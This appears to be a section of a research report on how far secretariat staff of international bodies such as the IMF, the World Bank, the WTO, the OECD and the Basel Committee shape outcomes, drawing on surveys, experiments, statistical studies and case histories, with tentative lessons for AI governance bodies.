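| Monitoring | Governments report on themselves | The secretariat also uses other sources, including its own inspections |
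| Punishment | Naming and shaming | Economic sanctions |
| Decisions | A few powerful members dominate | All members can take part |

The respondents then judged how far member states would comply with the organisation's rules. Economic sanctions raised the average answer by 0.17 points on a scale from −2 to 2, and open decision-making raised it by 0.145. The estimates for monitoring (0.076) and outside experts (0.060) were too small to distinguish from zero.

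On this scale, "barely comply" scores −1 and "comply" scores 1, so an increase of 0.17 is equivalent to about 8 or 9 people in every hundred moving from the first answer to the second. The equivalent is about 7 people for open decision-making and 3 for outside experts. Together the four features explained less than 1% of the variation in answers, so staff disagreements about compliance evidently had little to do with the description they were given.

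Tokhi and colleagues treat open decision-making as a measure of legitimacy, and conclude that legitimacy leads to compliance. The experiment supports the narrower claim that staff expect governments to obey an organisation more readily if all its members have a say. In a simple version of the analysis that left out the "don't know" answers, this effect was smaller and the evidence for it weaker, while the evidence for the effect of sanctions was stronger.

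The result for knowledge is even weaker evidence about expert authority. Every respondent read about an organisation with experts, and the descriptions differed only in whether outsiders helped the staff. A government might respect both arrangements equally and still ignore an organisation with no expertise. The figures also don't show that sanctions matter more than outside experts, because the two estimates differ by 0.11 and the standard errors imply an uncertainty of roughly 0.18 either way in that difference.

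This was a January 2024 working paper whose conclusion had not yet been written, so its results are provisional. It reports only the separate effect of each feature. An earlier conference abstract, Tokhi, Binder and Tuncer-Ebetürk's *Why Do States Comply With International Institutions?*, raised the question of how the features work together. Studying combinations would better test the theory of expert authority, since outside experts might help a body that people already consider fair but do nothing for one that a few powerful states control.

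### Staff can misread the evidence too

Tokhi and colleagues justify surveying staff partly by saying that international officials are impartial. An experiment on people who do similar work gives some reason to doubt this. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,053 World Bank staff and 825 officials at the UK's Department for International Development, which then managed British foreign aid, with response rates of 43% and 72% respectively.

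Participants saw a table of results and had to say which of two conclusions it supported. For some, the table was about whether a cream cured skin rashes. For others, the same numbers were about whether raising the minimum wage increased the incomes of the poorest 40%. The researchers chose numbers that would mislead anyone who read the table hastily, as in this invented example:

| | Places where poor people's incomes rose | Places where they fell | Share where they rose |
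|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the minimum wage | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Did not raise it | 40 | 10 | 80% |

The percentages, which the reader has to work out, are evidence against the higher minimum wage. A hasty reader sees that 150 is much bigger than 50 or 40 and concludes that it helped.

In the experiment, 65% of participants gave the right answer about the skin cream, but only 45% did so about the minimum wage. Guessing would have produced about 50%. Economists did better than others on both questions, but people who worked on poverty did no better than their colleagues.

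Participants were also more likely to misread the minimum wage table when its result conflicted with their political views. When the table showed that a higher minimum wage had reduced poor people's incomes, participants who most favoured equality were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read it correctly than those with neutral views. When it showed that incomes had risen, those who most favoured larger income differences were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly. Political views made no detectable difference to answers about the skin cream.

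These political effects are convincing but fairly small, and they probably don't explain most of the 20-point gap between the two questions. The minimum-wage version was harder to read, and its details about migration, mobile capital and rival economic theories, which came before the table, may have distracted some participants. Participants also got no reward for answering correctly, and an adviser preparing a real loan would presumably take more time.

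A second experiment asked participants to choose between two treatments for an imaginary disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One had a certain result, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the question described the certain result as 4,000 people saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% when it described the result as 8,000 deaths. The two versions weren't quite equivalent, because the first did not state that everyone else would die, but the difference in responses is very large. It suggests that an official who drafts the options for a minister could affect the decision through wording alone.

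Discussion helped with only one of these problems. At a retreat for economists from the British department, 81 people answered the questions alone in the morning, and nearly all answered again in pairs in the afternoon. The pairs read the table 12% more accurately, although some of that improvement may have come from seeing it a second time. They were just as susceptible to the wording about deaths and lives saved. One person can point out that the other has misread a table, but when both prefer the gamble, neither has a similar mistake to point out.

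The experiments are evidence about individuals and do not by themselves support conclusions about an organisation's advice. If half the staff misread evidence in favour of higher minimum wages and half misread it against them, the errors might cancel out, or staff might discover them by arguing. The errors would push the advice in one direction only if most of the staff, or the few who drafted it, shared an outlook. In *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, a presentation he gave as the British department's chief economist, Dercon (2016) cautioned that the results did not mean the organisations themselves were biased.

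The British participants, national civil servants of the kind who review an international body's advice for a government, were no more accurate than the World Bank's staff. A ministry that checks a secretariat's draft may therefore miss a mistake that suits its own officials' views, or may change a passage that was right.

### What might carry over to AI bodies

Of the bodies working on AI, the OECD is the easiest to judge from these studies because the Potsdam survey covered it, though not its work on AI. The OECD's authority on tax did not extend to debt management, so there is little reason to assume it will extend to AI. Finance ministries had decades of experience with the OECD's tax work, while the officials who now deal with AI may know it mainly from conferences or questionnaires.

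AI bodies also have little impact so far for officials to rate. The testing network published its full guidance on automated evaluations only in July 2026, and no official could yet know whether it has made AI safer. Officials might withhold their trust until there are results, or they might judge a new body by what they can already see, including who pays its staff and which governments they come from. In the second case, impartiality could matter more for AI than it did for finance and agriculture. The early arguments over the UN's scientific panel fit this possibility, since they were largely about its independence and membership. But a panel's public critics may care about different things from the officials who read its report.

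The knowledge gap is harder to apply to AI. In the Potsdam survey, the gap was between a ministry and a secretariat, but AI adds a developer that may know more than both. The imagined health ministry worried about a dangerous virus might be unable to test the model itself, and OECD staff may never have had access to the version without safeguards. The developer, by contrast, would have tested it for months. The ministry might defer to the developer, despite the company's interest in a reassuring answer, or to an institute such as Britain's AISI, if the institute has had access. It might still defer to the OECD, because an official who doesn't understand the subject can't easily tell that the OECD doesn't know the answer.

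Most AI bodies cannot force governments to do anything. In the Potsdam survey, objectivity and the knowledge gap were statistically significant when officials saw an organisation as having little power to coerce, but not when they saw it as having a lot. This might mean that the ITU and the OECD depend more on seeming objective than the European Commission, which can fine a company or refuse to cite a standard. The evidence for this difference is weak because the estimates for the two groups were too imprecise to rule out equal effects.

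The experiments on judgement probably apply to AI staff more directly, since there is no obvious reason why they would read tables better than World Bank economists do. An evaluator who believes that advanced AI is extremely dangerous may be quicker to accept a result showing that safeguards failed, and one who thinks the danger is exaggerated may look harder for a flaw in the test. The way staff word a result could matter too. "The filter blocked 95 of 100 dangerous requests" and "the filter let through 5 of 100 dangerous requests" describe the same result, but a minister might approve the model after reading the first and delay it after reading the second.

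In a better test of expert authority, researchers would show AI officials the same piece of advice, randomly attributed to the OECD, a national testing institute, a developer or nobody, and ask whether they wanted someone to check it before they acted on it. Neither the Potsdam survey nor the compliance experiment did this. If fewer officials wanted a check when they saw the OECD's name, that would be good evidence of deference.

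The main difficulty would be finding enough officials. If researchers approached one person in each of the UN's 193 member states and matched the Potsdam response rate, they would get about 73 answers. If they split those respondents between two versions of the advice, they could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from about 67% to 34% in the share who wanted a check. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take nearly 800 people. Asking each official about several pieces of advice would reduce the number needed, and including regulators and testing institutes as well as ministries would increase the number available.

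## Statistical studies of the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO

The IMF attached more than 15,000 policy conditions to its loans between 1980 and 2016, whereas researchers may struggle to find a few hundred AI officials to survey. Each condition is a recorded decision about a particular country, and researchers can usually find out which official was responsible for it. Records like these from the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO provide much stronger evidence about staff influence than anything available on AI standards, although none of them concerns AI.

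### How staff prepare loans and rulings

When a government asks the IMF for a loan, a staff member called a mission chief leads a small team that negotiates the conditions. These might include cutting public spending, raising a tax or selling a state-owned bank. If the government misses one of the "hard" conditions, it may not get the next instalment. The Executive Board formally approves the conditions but rarely redrafts them, according to *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis, 2024). Mission chiefs typically work on a country for two or three years and then move to another.

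The World Bank attaches conditions mainly to loans that support a government's general budget, which make up about a quarter of its lending. Clark and Dolan (2021) studied these loans in *Pleasing the Principal*. Bank staff and the government agree on a list of "prior actions", such as passing a law or publishing a report, and the government must complete them before the Board approves the loan, which usually takes six months or less. A department at the Bank oversees the process, and in 2012 it concluded that loans should have seven or eight conditions instead of ten or eleven.

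At the WTO, three panellists hear a complaint by one country about another's trade policy. Most are current or former trade diplomats who do this work part-time. *Who Guards the “Guardians of the System”?* (Pauwelyn and Pelc, 2022) identifies eight kinds of work that WTO staff do in disputes, starting with suggesting possible panellists to the two sides. Before the panellists first meet to discuss the case, staff send them an "issues paper" that sets out the facts, the legal questions and the most relevant past rulings. Staff also draft the panellists' questions, take part in their private deliberations and help draft the report. The panellists have the final say, and the report appears in their names.

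### What changes when the IMF sends a different official

A mission chief who demands 40 conditions may be stricter than a colleague who demands 25, or may just be working with a country in worse trouble. Lang and colleagues separated these explanations with a method from research on courts, where economists estimate a judge's harshness from the sentences that judge gave in other cases. They collected the postings of 835 mission chiefs between 1980 and 2016 and, for each country, estimated the chief's strictness only from the other countries where the chief had worked.

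One chief, for example, was responsible for Jamaica in the 1980s, then Chile, then Argentina in the 1990s. Suppose that Jamaica and Chile would each normally have received 30 conditions, given the country and the year, but received 36 and 33 under this chief. The chief's average deviation is 15%. If mission chiefs made no difference, that figure would tell researchers nothing about how many conditions Argentina received. (The postings are real, but the numbers of conditions are invented.)

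The main comparison used 198 mission chiefs with at least three missions each. A chief whose record elsewhere was one standard deviation more demanding than average set 6–7% more conditions, or about two extra in a typical year of a loan programme. The 95% range is wide, from about 1.5% to 12%.

Lang and colleagues also read 15,790 conditions and coded whether each one limited public spending, raised taxes or gave markets a larger role. They then checked whether a chief who had often demanded a certain type of condition in other countries also demanded it in the current one.

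| Type of hard condition | Approximate increase if the chief demanded more of this type elsewhere (by one standard deviation) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | −1% | No |
| Finance | 0% | No |
| Trade and exchange rates | 4% | No |
| Privatisation | 6% | Yes |
| Social policy and labour | 8% | Yes |
| Limits on public spending | 0% | No |
| Tax increases | 13% | Yes |
| More scope for markets | 5% | Yes |

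This pattern makes sense because nearly every IMF programme contains conditions on debt and finance, often in a standard format, so chiefs have little reason to write their own. They seem to have more choice over conditions that the IMF uses less often. But because tax and market conditions are fairly rare, an increase of 13% or 5% probably amounts to less than one extra condition a year.

A single change of staff could have a larger effect. Haiti's IMF programme had no market-liberalising conditions in 2006, under a chief whose record in other countries leaned left. In 2007 a chief with a right-leaning record took over and added five, on privatising a port, industrial parks, a telephone company and a bank. The next chief leaned left, and the number fell to one in 2008 and none in 2009. Some of this might have happened anyway, since the IMF need not repeat a demand to sell a bank once the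 government has sold it.

Education seems to explain some of the differences. Chiefs who had studied at American universities where economists were more favourable to government intervention, such as Harvard, set about 13% fewer spending limits and 10% fewer market-oriented conditions than chiefs from universities in neither this tradition nor the American free-market one. Chiefs from more free-market departments, such as Chicago, did not differ clearly from that comparison group. The results therefore fit better with interventionist training leading chiefs to demand less than with free-market training leading them to demand more cuts and liberalisation, which is how the article's introduction presents the finding. Education may not be the cause, however, since people who distrust free markets may choose not to study in Chicago.

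In Lang and colleagues' model, the country, the period and economic conditions explained 44% of the variation, and adding the identity of the mission chief raised this to 61%. But adding about 200 individuals to a model with only 1,110 observations would raise the share by ten points or more even if they made no difference. The comparison with each chief's record in other countries is much better evidence of the chiefs' influence.

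The main threat to the result is that the IMF may choose chiefs based on what it wants from a country. Suppose its managers learn that a finance minister is privately willing to sell the railways, and send a chief who has handled privatisations before. The chief's record would then predict the new conditions, even though the managers and the minister had already settled the policy. Lang and colleagues found that a country's measured economic and political circumstances did not predict the leaning of its next chief. IMF insiders also say that appointments depend mostly on an official's career stage. This evidence makes the problem less likely, but a private conversation with a minister wouldn't appear in the data.

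Lang and colleagues call the differences "ideological biases", but the statistics only measure how a chief departs from the average, which may itself be wrong. A chief who demands fewer privatisations than usual may have good reasons to think they would fail. The differences are still strong evidence of staff influence, because the official changes while the organisation's members and formal rules remain largely the same. This evidence applies best to organisations that put one person in charge of work on a country. Where staff work in teams, their differences may cancel out.

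### Easier terms for America's friends

The best-known evidence for state control also comes from the IMF. Stone's statistical work supports his theory that powerful members leave ordinary business to staff and intervene when the stakes are high. In a 2004 study of lending in Africa, he found that the IMF enforced its conditions less strictly on countries with close ties to their former colonial powers, as Clark and Dolan recount. In 2008 he reported that the IMF's conditions covered fewer policy areas for countries that received more American aid or voted with the United States at the UN.

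Other researchers have found the same tilt by looking at the UN Security Council, where ten of the fifteen members hold temporary seats. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland reported in 2015 that temporary members received 30% fewer IMF conditions. *Limits of Expertise*, a working paper from April 2026, still treats influence by powerful states as widely recognised, and notes that temporary members also get larger IMF loans. A seat gives a country a vote that the United States may want, but is unlikely to change the country's economic policies suddenly. Better terms for temporary members are therefore stronger evidence of political favours than better terms for countries that are generally friendly towards the United States.

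These studies rarely show who asked for the easier terms that some borrowers got. An American official may have telephoned the IMF's management, or staff may have guessed what the Americans wanted. Staff may also have trusted a borrower because its ministers shared their economic beliefs. Other researchers have found that such shared beliefs make the IMF more lenient. If those ministers' governments also tended to vote with the United States, researchers could mistake the effect of shared beliefs for American pressure.

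Clark and Dolan tested which of these happens at the World Bank. They used the Bank's database of conditions on budget-support loans from 2005 to October 2018, with 595 loans in the simplest comparison. For each borrower, they measured how far its votes on important questions in the UN General Assembly were from those of the United States in the year before the loan. They compared each country with itself at other times, so that permanent differences between countries would not affect the result.

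Their March 2020 manuscript reports that a borrower received about 5% more conditions, covering about 10% more policy areas, when its distance from the United States was one standard deviation greater. The 95% range for the increase in conditions is roughly 1% to 9%. On a loan with eight conditions, a 5% increase is less than half a condition. Moving from the closest position in the data to the most distant would mean about 30% more conditions and 60% more policy areas, but few countries ever move that far.

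Clark and Dolan doubt that borrowers trade votes for easier terms at the World Bank. Neither temporary members of the UN Security Council nor countries with a seat on the Bank's Board received noticeably fewer conditions. The officials Clark and Dolan interviewed could not remember anyone asking staff to weaken a loan's conditions. One official, who had represented the United States at both the IMF and the Bank, recalled ambassadors getting in touch about IMF agreements but not about Bank conditions.

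They think staff produce the tilt themselves. Staff may want to please the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, especially because donors decide every three years how much to give to the Bank's fund for poor countries. They may also share American views about which governments are responsible. In 2006–2015 about a quarter of the Bank's staff were US citizens, compared with 6% from India, the next most common nationality. The officials interviewed did not believe that staff deliberately remove conditions for America's friends, but some found it plausible that staff hurry a favoured borrower's loan. That could mean fewer conditions, because a government that has to finish its reforms in three months can't finish as many.

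The finding is less secure than Lang and colleagues' main result. When Clark and Dolan dropped loans with missing data instead of estimating the missing values, they lost over 40% of their sample and no longer found a significant effect on the number of conditions. That effect also lost significance when they allowed for differences between individual years. The effect on the number of policy areas remained significant in both checks. Clark and Dolan argue that the year-by-year adjustment is unnecessary because average conditions changed little over time, apart from the reduction after 2012.

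A more serious threat is that a new government can change a country's foreign policy and its economic policy together. If voters replace a socialist government with one that votes more often with the United States and has already started reforming the banks, World Bank staff might ask for fewer reforms because less is left to do. Comparing a country with itself over time doesn't solve this problem, since the government changes within the same country. Clark and Dolan checked whether borrowers' economic ideology explained the result, but they gave each country a single average score, which couldn't capture a change of government.

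Earlier studies suggest that American governments also play an active part. *World Bank Independence* (Fleck and Kilby, 2001, revised 2005) examined lending to 110 countries from 1968 to 2002 and found that American influence varied between presidential administrations. *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?* (Kersting and Kilby, 2016) reanalysed four studies of the Bank and found that their evidence of US influence came from years of divided American government. Kersting and Kilby suggest that a president with less control over America's own foreign aid may try to get more through the Bank.

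Staff behaviour might depend on which party controlled Congress if staff were watching Washington closely and adjusting to each administration, but it should not depend much on this if they were simply acting on beliefs they shared with Americans. Kersting and Kilby's reanalysis came before Clark and Dolan's study, so it can't show whether the tilt in loan conditions follows the same pattern.

Clark and Dolan cite *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending* (2018), by Malik and Stone, as a study that does not find a political tilt at the Bank. It examines individual projects and how multinational companies might influence them, while much of the earlier work compared whole countries. Malik and Stone point out that the Bank's evaluations of projects affect the evaluations of the people who manage them, so staff may have career reasons to favour a project that have nothing to do with pleasing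 the United States.

### Routine loans and important ones

Staff and powerful states can both have a lot of influence if they decide different cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 IMF loans, each would normally have 30 conditions. The United States has no interest in 90 of the loans, and a demanding mission chief adds two conditions to each of those. The United States cares a great deal about the other ten and gets ten conditions removed from each, whoever the chief is. Across all 100 loans, a demanding chief adds an average of 1.8 conditions and the United States removes an average of one. A researcher who compared those averages might conclude that staff matter more, even though the United States got its way on all ten loans it cared about.

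Lang and colleagues tested this idea by dividing borrowers according to how similarly they voted to the United States at the UN. If Stone is right, how demanding a mission chief tends to be should matter less in countries that vote more like the United States. The table shows how many more conditions a country received when its chief's record elsewhere was one standard deviation more demanding. The estimates come from a model without the economic controls.

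| Borrowers | Increase in conditions | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8% | 2% to 14% |
| The half that voted most like the United States | 7% | −1% to 15% |
| The half that voted least like the United States | 12% | 5% to 20% |
| All except the quarter that voted most like the United States | 12% | 5% to 19% |

Lang and colleagues conclude that staff biases shape only those programmes that matter little to powerful members. Their results suggest this but don't establish it. The effect of staff biases is statistically significant among countries politically further from the United States and not among its friends, but the uncertainty ranges for these two halves of the sample overlap a great deal. The two estimates differ by about 0.05 on the study's logarithmic scale, with a margin of error of roughly 0.11 either way. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and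 the main text of the article includes no test of it.

The last row fits Stone's theory somewhat better. Leaving out the closest quarter of borrowers raises the estimate from 8% to 12%, which suggests that mission chiefs may matter very little in that quarter. A separate estimate for those countries would be a better test. A better measure of importance would also help, because a country can matter a great deal to Washington without voting with it. The US Treasury might intervene for a borrower with an American military base or a dangerous neighbour, even if that borrower had voted against the US for years.

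Clark and Dolan's findings also make it harder to separate routine cases from important ones. If Bank staff favour America's friends without being asked, the United States has some influence even over loans that none of its officials has looked at.

The evidence that staff influence ordinary IMF loans is stronger than the evidence that this influence disappears when the United States cares about a loan. Both claims are more convincing than the idea that staff alone or states alone decide everything. Dreher and Lang's (2016) broad review of research on international organisations similarly found that politicians, bureaucrats and interest groups all influence what these bodies do.

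### Who writes the WTO's rulings?

The mission chief behind a set of IMF conditions is known, but in 2004 the WTO stopped naming the staff who worked on its reports. In *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity*, Pauwelyn and Pelc used the text of WTO panel reports to find out who had drafted them.

Stylometry is a way to infer who wrote a text from habits that writers barely notice, such as how often they use common words. A researcher first builds a profile of each possible author from texts that person is known to have written, then looks for the profile closest to the disputed text. This invented example uses each word's frequency per thousand words.

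| Word | Panellist's own writing | Staff lawyer's own writing | Disputed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| However | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Thus | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Whether | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The report differs from the panellist's writing by a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and from the staff lawyer's by 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the lawyer is the more likely author. Real analyses normally use many more features and adjust for some words being much more common than others.

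Pauwelyn and Pelc used two text-analysis methods and found that staff had much more influence than panellists over how WTO panel reports were written. They called the findings "unambiguous" in a passage quoted in *How Will Authors React if Software Can Identify Authorship of WTO Dispute Rulings?* (2022). Staff appeared to do most of the drafting in the disputes that mattered most to the trading system. The reports with more staff input also had the greatest effect on later WTO law.

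They tried a similar method on a 2019 dissent in a dispute between China and the United States. WTO rules keep dissents anonymous, but the analysis pointed to the American member of the Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel rulings. There were only three candidates, which makes attribution much easier than in a panel case where more than ten staff members may have helped.

Writing style can be misleading evidence of authorship even when the statistics are clear. Panellists may write differently in a ruling than in a speech or an academic article, and they may adopt the WTO's house style. A report also contains long descriptions of the facts and the parties' arguments. If staff write 147 pages of a 150-page report and the panellists write the three that explain who won and why, the report as a whole will look like the staff's work.

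Armin Steinbach objects more broadly in *Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?* that stylometry reveals who chose the words but not who was responsible for the ideas, and that it doesn't show what panellists and staff said to each other. A report could have the same style whether the panellists told a lawyer exactly what to conclude or the lawyer persuaded them of a conclusion in the issues paper.

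Pauwelyn and Pelc accept that panellists may control the outcome, but they think drafting and deciding are hard to separate. Staff can steer a panel before its first discussion by choosing the legal questions and past cases for an issues paper. The wording matters too, because later panels often follow earlier rulings. A sentence defining an illegal subsidy might affect dozens of countries outside the original dispute, yet the panellists may have paid it little attention because it didn't change who won. This is a good reason to take drafting seriously, but it does not show that staff usually determine who wins.

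Pauwelyn and Pelc answered Steinbach in "Does It Matter Who Writes Legal Rulings? It Depends," a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk! In *Unmasking the Phantom of the Opera*, Marceau and Venkataraman (2022) responded to Pauwelyn and Pelc's companion article and discussed whether the WTO has a "hidden" Secretariat.

In December 2019 the chair of the WTO's Appellate Body called for the director of its separate secretariat to resign, alleging that the director had tried to guide members towards rulings that matched his own views. The allegation concerns the substance of rulings, which stylometry can't measure, but it comes from one person during a bitter institutional crisis. It also concerns appeals, while the main authorship study looked at panels.

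Governments can keep control even when staff have a large role. Pauwelyn and Pelc argue that governments created the legal staff to keep panellists in check. In 1981 a panel made such obvious legal mistakes in a case about Spanish soybean oil that governments rejected its ruling by consensus. Governments feared that professional judges would be less sensitive to their interests, so they kept diplomats on the panels and set up a legal office to help. The office had three staff in the 1980s, and by 2018 the WTO's legal divisions had 90 permanent staff in total.

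The United States also pressed for a separate division for disputes over anti-dumping duties and similar measures, which it uses often. This fits the view that powerful states shape a secretariat in advance so that they seldom have to interfere with its work. But Pauwelyn and Pelc think the staff have outgrown the role governments gave them. Each new ruling adds to the law that part-time panellists have to master, so they depend more and more on the staff, who work on it every day.

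This may be why WTO staff seem to write most in the most important disputes, although Stone's theory might lead one to expect the opposite. Important disputes tend to be complicated, and panellists need more help with them. A dispute can also be important for trade law even if neither the United States nor the European Union badly wants to win it. A better test would compare equally complex disputes that differ in how much they matter to a powerful member.

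Only the panels and the Secretariat currently see the issues papers. If these were published, researchers could measure the staff's influence on decisions more easily. They could see how often panels rejected the staff's analysis, and whether staff had already changed their minds after hearing from the panellists. Knowing which staff worked on each case would also help. Pauwelyn and Pelc (2025), in *Are WTO rulings biased?*, used the random allocation of Appellate Body members to study whether their nationality affected rulings over 25 years. If the WTO again named the lawyers on each dispute, researchers could follow them from case to case, as Lang and colleagues followed mission chiefs. They could then check whether certain kinds of argument tended to succeed when a particular lawyer assisted the panel.

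## Case histories from economic institutions and the comparison with AI bodies

Studies that follow the same officials through dozens of loans or disputes can show that staff tend to make a difference, but not how they made it in a particular negotiation. Case histories are better for that because they trace a single text or number from the first proposal to the final decision. The three below concern company tax, bank capital and a ranking of business regulation. They are direct evidence about economic institutions, but any conclusions about AI bodies are inferred. They are also unusual cases, which attracted attention because the members were deadlocked or something had gone wrong.

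### The OECD's plan for taxing multinational companies

Under rules dating from the 1920s, a country can normally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there. A firm that sells advertising to Kenyans from an office in Dublin may therefore owe Kenya nothing on its profits. By 2019 governments in the Inclusive Framework, the OECD's forum for tax negotiations, had three competing proposals for changing this. They had agreed that they needed the outline of a single approach by January 2020.

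OECD staff wrote the *Secretariat Proposal for a "Unified Approach" under Pillar One* and released it for public comment on 9 October 2019, eight days after discussing it with government delegates. It carried a notice that it did not represent the members' consensus. Staff built it from what three earlier proposals had in common. All three would have given more taxing rights to the countries where a company's customers or users live, even if the company had no office there.

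The proposals differed over which companies and which profits to include. One referred specifically to digital businesses, and another was broader. Two would have shared out part of a company's "non-routine" profit, the profit left after a normal return on ordinary activities such as distribution. The third started from total profit. The Secretariat chose large consumer-facing businesses, digital or not, and a formula that shared out only an approximation of the non-routine profit. It called this share Amount A. Amount B was a fixed return for basic marketing and distribution, and Amount C was a system for preventing and settling disputes.

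The choice of which profits to share greatly affected how much countries could tax. A hypothetical company might make €2 billion in profit, of which €1.2 billion is routine. If countries share a quarter of the remaining €800 million, they can tax €200 million between them. If they share a quarter of all the profit, they can tax €500 million. The Secretariat left governments to negotiate the percentage, but it had already proposed which profits the percentage would apply to.

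It is less clear whose preferences the design reflected. A design that covered more than digital businesses would have suited the United States, home to many of the largest technology companies, but the Secretariat's document does not name the governments behind the three proposals. Staff had consulted members extensively before writing it, so they may have chosen terms they already knew the most important governments would accept.

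The Secretariat also warned that if countries failed to agree, more of them would impose their own taxes on digital companies' revenue, which would damage investment and growth. Governments that believed this had a reason to accept a compromise they disliked, much as the member that preferred a compute threshold of 10^26 accepted a lower one when failure looked worse.

The design outlasted the deadline for a final agreement. A draft treaty to carry out Amount A appeared in October 2023 and would have affected roughly $200 billion in profits, according to the Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement*. It would also have banned new taxes on digital services. Taylor Wessing's *OECD publishes Pillar One convention* reports that governments could not yet sign it because Brazil, Colombia and India disagreed with some terms. According to International Tax Review's *Amount B reservations holding up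 pillar one agreement, OECD reveals*, only one member objected to the treaty itself, because of concerns about Amount B. The deadline passed in June 2024, and the United States withdrew from the whole project in January 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*.

A&M Tax, a consulting group, blames the impasse on the complexity of the rules as well as on politics. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *UN Digital Tax Talks Are Unlikely to Succeed Where OECD Failed* puts more weight on the countries that expected to lose revenue. Some governments also had the alternative of taxing digital services on their own. The Secretariat had presented such taxes as a danger to everyone, but they could be better than the treaty for a government that wanted the money.

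In 2026 the members began a new discussion instead of trying to revive the treaty, according to *No Summer Vacation (Yet) From Multilateral Tax Initiatives* (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* (Pinner, 2026) reports that the OECD announced on 30 October that members had asked it for a plan to continue the work. Staff will therefore write the first version again, even though their last design never became law. They had considerable influence over what governments negotiated but could not make governments sign.

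### How the Basel Committee arrived at 72.5%

Banks need capital, mainly shareholders' money, to absorb losses, and they need more of it when their loans are riskier. Large banks may estimate the risk with their own statistical models, which gives them a reason to build models that make their loans look safe. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision therefore negotiated an "output floor", which stops a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk) from falling below a set percentage of the figure given by the regulators' standard formula.

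Suppose a bank must hold capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted assets, which are €100 billion under the formula and €60 billion under the bank's own model. It needs €6 billion of capital without a floor, €7 billion with a floor of 70% of the formula's figure, and €7.5 billion with a floor of 75%. Neither floor would affect a bank whose model gave €80 billion.

The Basel Committee's members are central banks and bank supervisors, and they do most of the technical work themselves. Under its *Charter*, senior officials from the member institutions lead the standing groups, and experts from those institutions staff the working groups. The BIS provides a secretariat, whose professional staff are mostly on temporary loan from the members. The secretariat's listed duties are mainly to support the groups, coordinate between them, pass on information and keep records. The Committee decides by consensus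 and seeks endorsement of its major decisions from a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision.

In June 2017 the Committee's chairman, Stefan Ingves, was pushing for a floor that would reach 75% in 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Global Bank-Capital Talks Falter as Germany Hardens Dissent* (2017). He said the "vast majority" of members supported the plan. The United States was the keenest advocate of the floor and France its strongest opponent. The governor of the Bank of France called 75% unacceptable because it would constrain half of the international banks. His central bank said a 70% floor would constrain a quarter of them, according to GlobalCapital's *When does Basel III become Basel IV?*.

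Germany's central bank had been leaning towards accepting the plan, but the French took their case to the German government, which was more sympathetic. By October, Europe was asking for 70% and the United States for 75%, and the negotiators split the difference, according to an unnamed source in BusinessMirror's *Regulators seek Washington breakthrough in Basel talks*. The governors and heads of supervision adopted 72.5% on 7 December. *Basel III*, an account from the German supervisor BaFin, quotes its president, Felix Hufeld, as saying that he hadn't wanted any floor and that the compromise was "probably right on the limits" of what BaFin could accept.

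There is little sign of the secretariat in this episode. The chairman had a preference, and members moved away from it, but he was the governor of Sweden's central bank, not a member of staff. The final number is exactly halfway between the American and European positions, which leaves little for staff influence to explain. However, the press accounts rely on anonymous people close to the talks, who might not have thought a secretariat official's suggestion worth mentioning.

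Staff or national experts may have had more influence over less well-known numbers. While the governors argued about the floor, the Committee was revising the standard formula to which the floor would apply. If a revision cut the invented bank's result from €100 billion to €96.6 billion, a 72.5% floor would come to about €70 billion, the same as a 70% floor before the revision. Germany had wanted the formula to respond more closely to risk, and Hufeld counted that change as a success. There is no evidence that anyone used the formula to undo part of the compromise, but if someone did, a study of the 72.5% figure alone could miss it.

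The case also suggests caution about the BIS's high standing on banking regulation in the Potsdam survey, because some of the officials surveyed may have been thinking of rules that their own colleagues had written in Basel.

### The World Bank's altered rankings

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2020 people inside the Bank reported irregularities in the data for two editions. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed about 80,000 documents, interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees, and presented their findings in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021). The Bank's Board authorised publication of the investigation on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, *Statement on Release of Investigation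 into Data Irregularities in Doing Business*, 2021), and the Bank stopped producing the rankings.

China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and the team's finished draft for 2018 put it 85th. Chinese officials had repeatedly told the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was then asking its members for more capital, and China's support mattered. According to Machen and colleagues, Kim's aides asked the team to test adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons and asked about using only the better of the scores for Beijing and Shanghai. That would have raised the rankings of China's competitors too.

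A few of the team's leaders then looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change without affecting other countries' scores. They found three, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes. One change gave China more credit for a law on secured loans that experts had disagreed about. Together the changes added almost a point to China's score and moved it back to 78th. Each change could look like an ordinary judgement, but the leaders chose them for the result they would produce.

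For the 2020 edition, Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report and by then a director at the Bank, told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from the top of a list of the most improved countries. The team changed Saudi Arabia's data so that it overtook Jordan. The investigators thought the likely aim was to reward Saudi Arabia, which paid the Bank for advice, including on matters that *Doing Business* measured. Djankov also had the team leave out three reforms by Azerbaijan, although an internal check had confirmed most of that country's data. The investigators found no evidence that the president's office or the Board took part in these changes.

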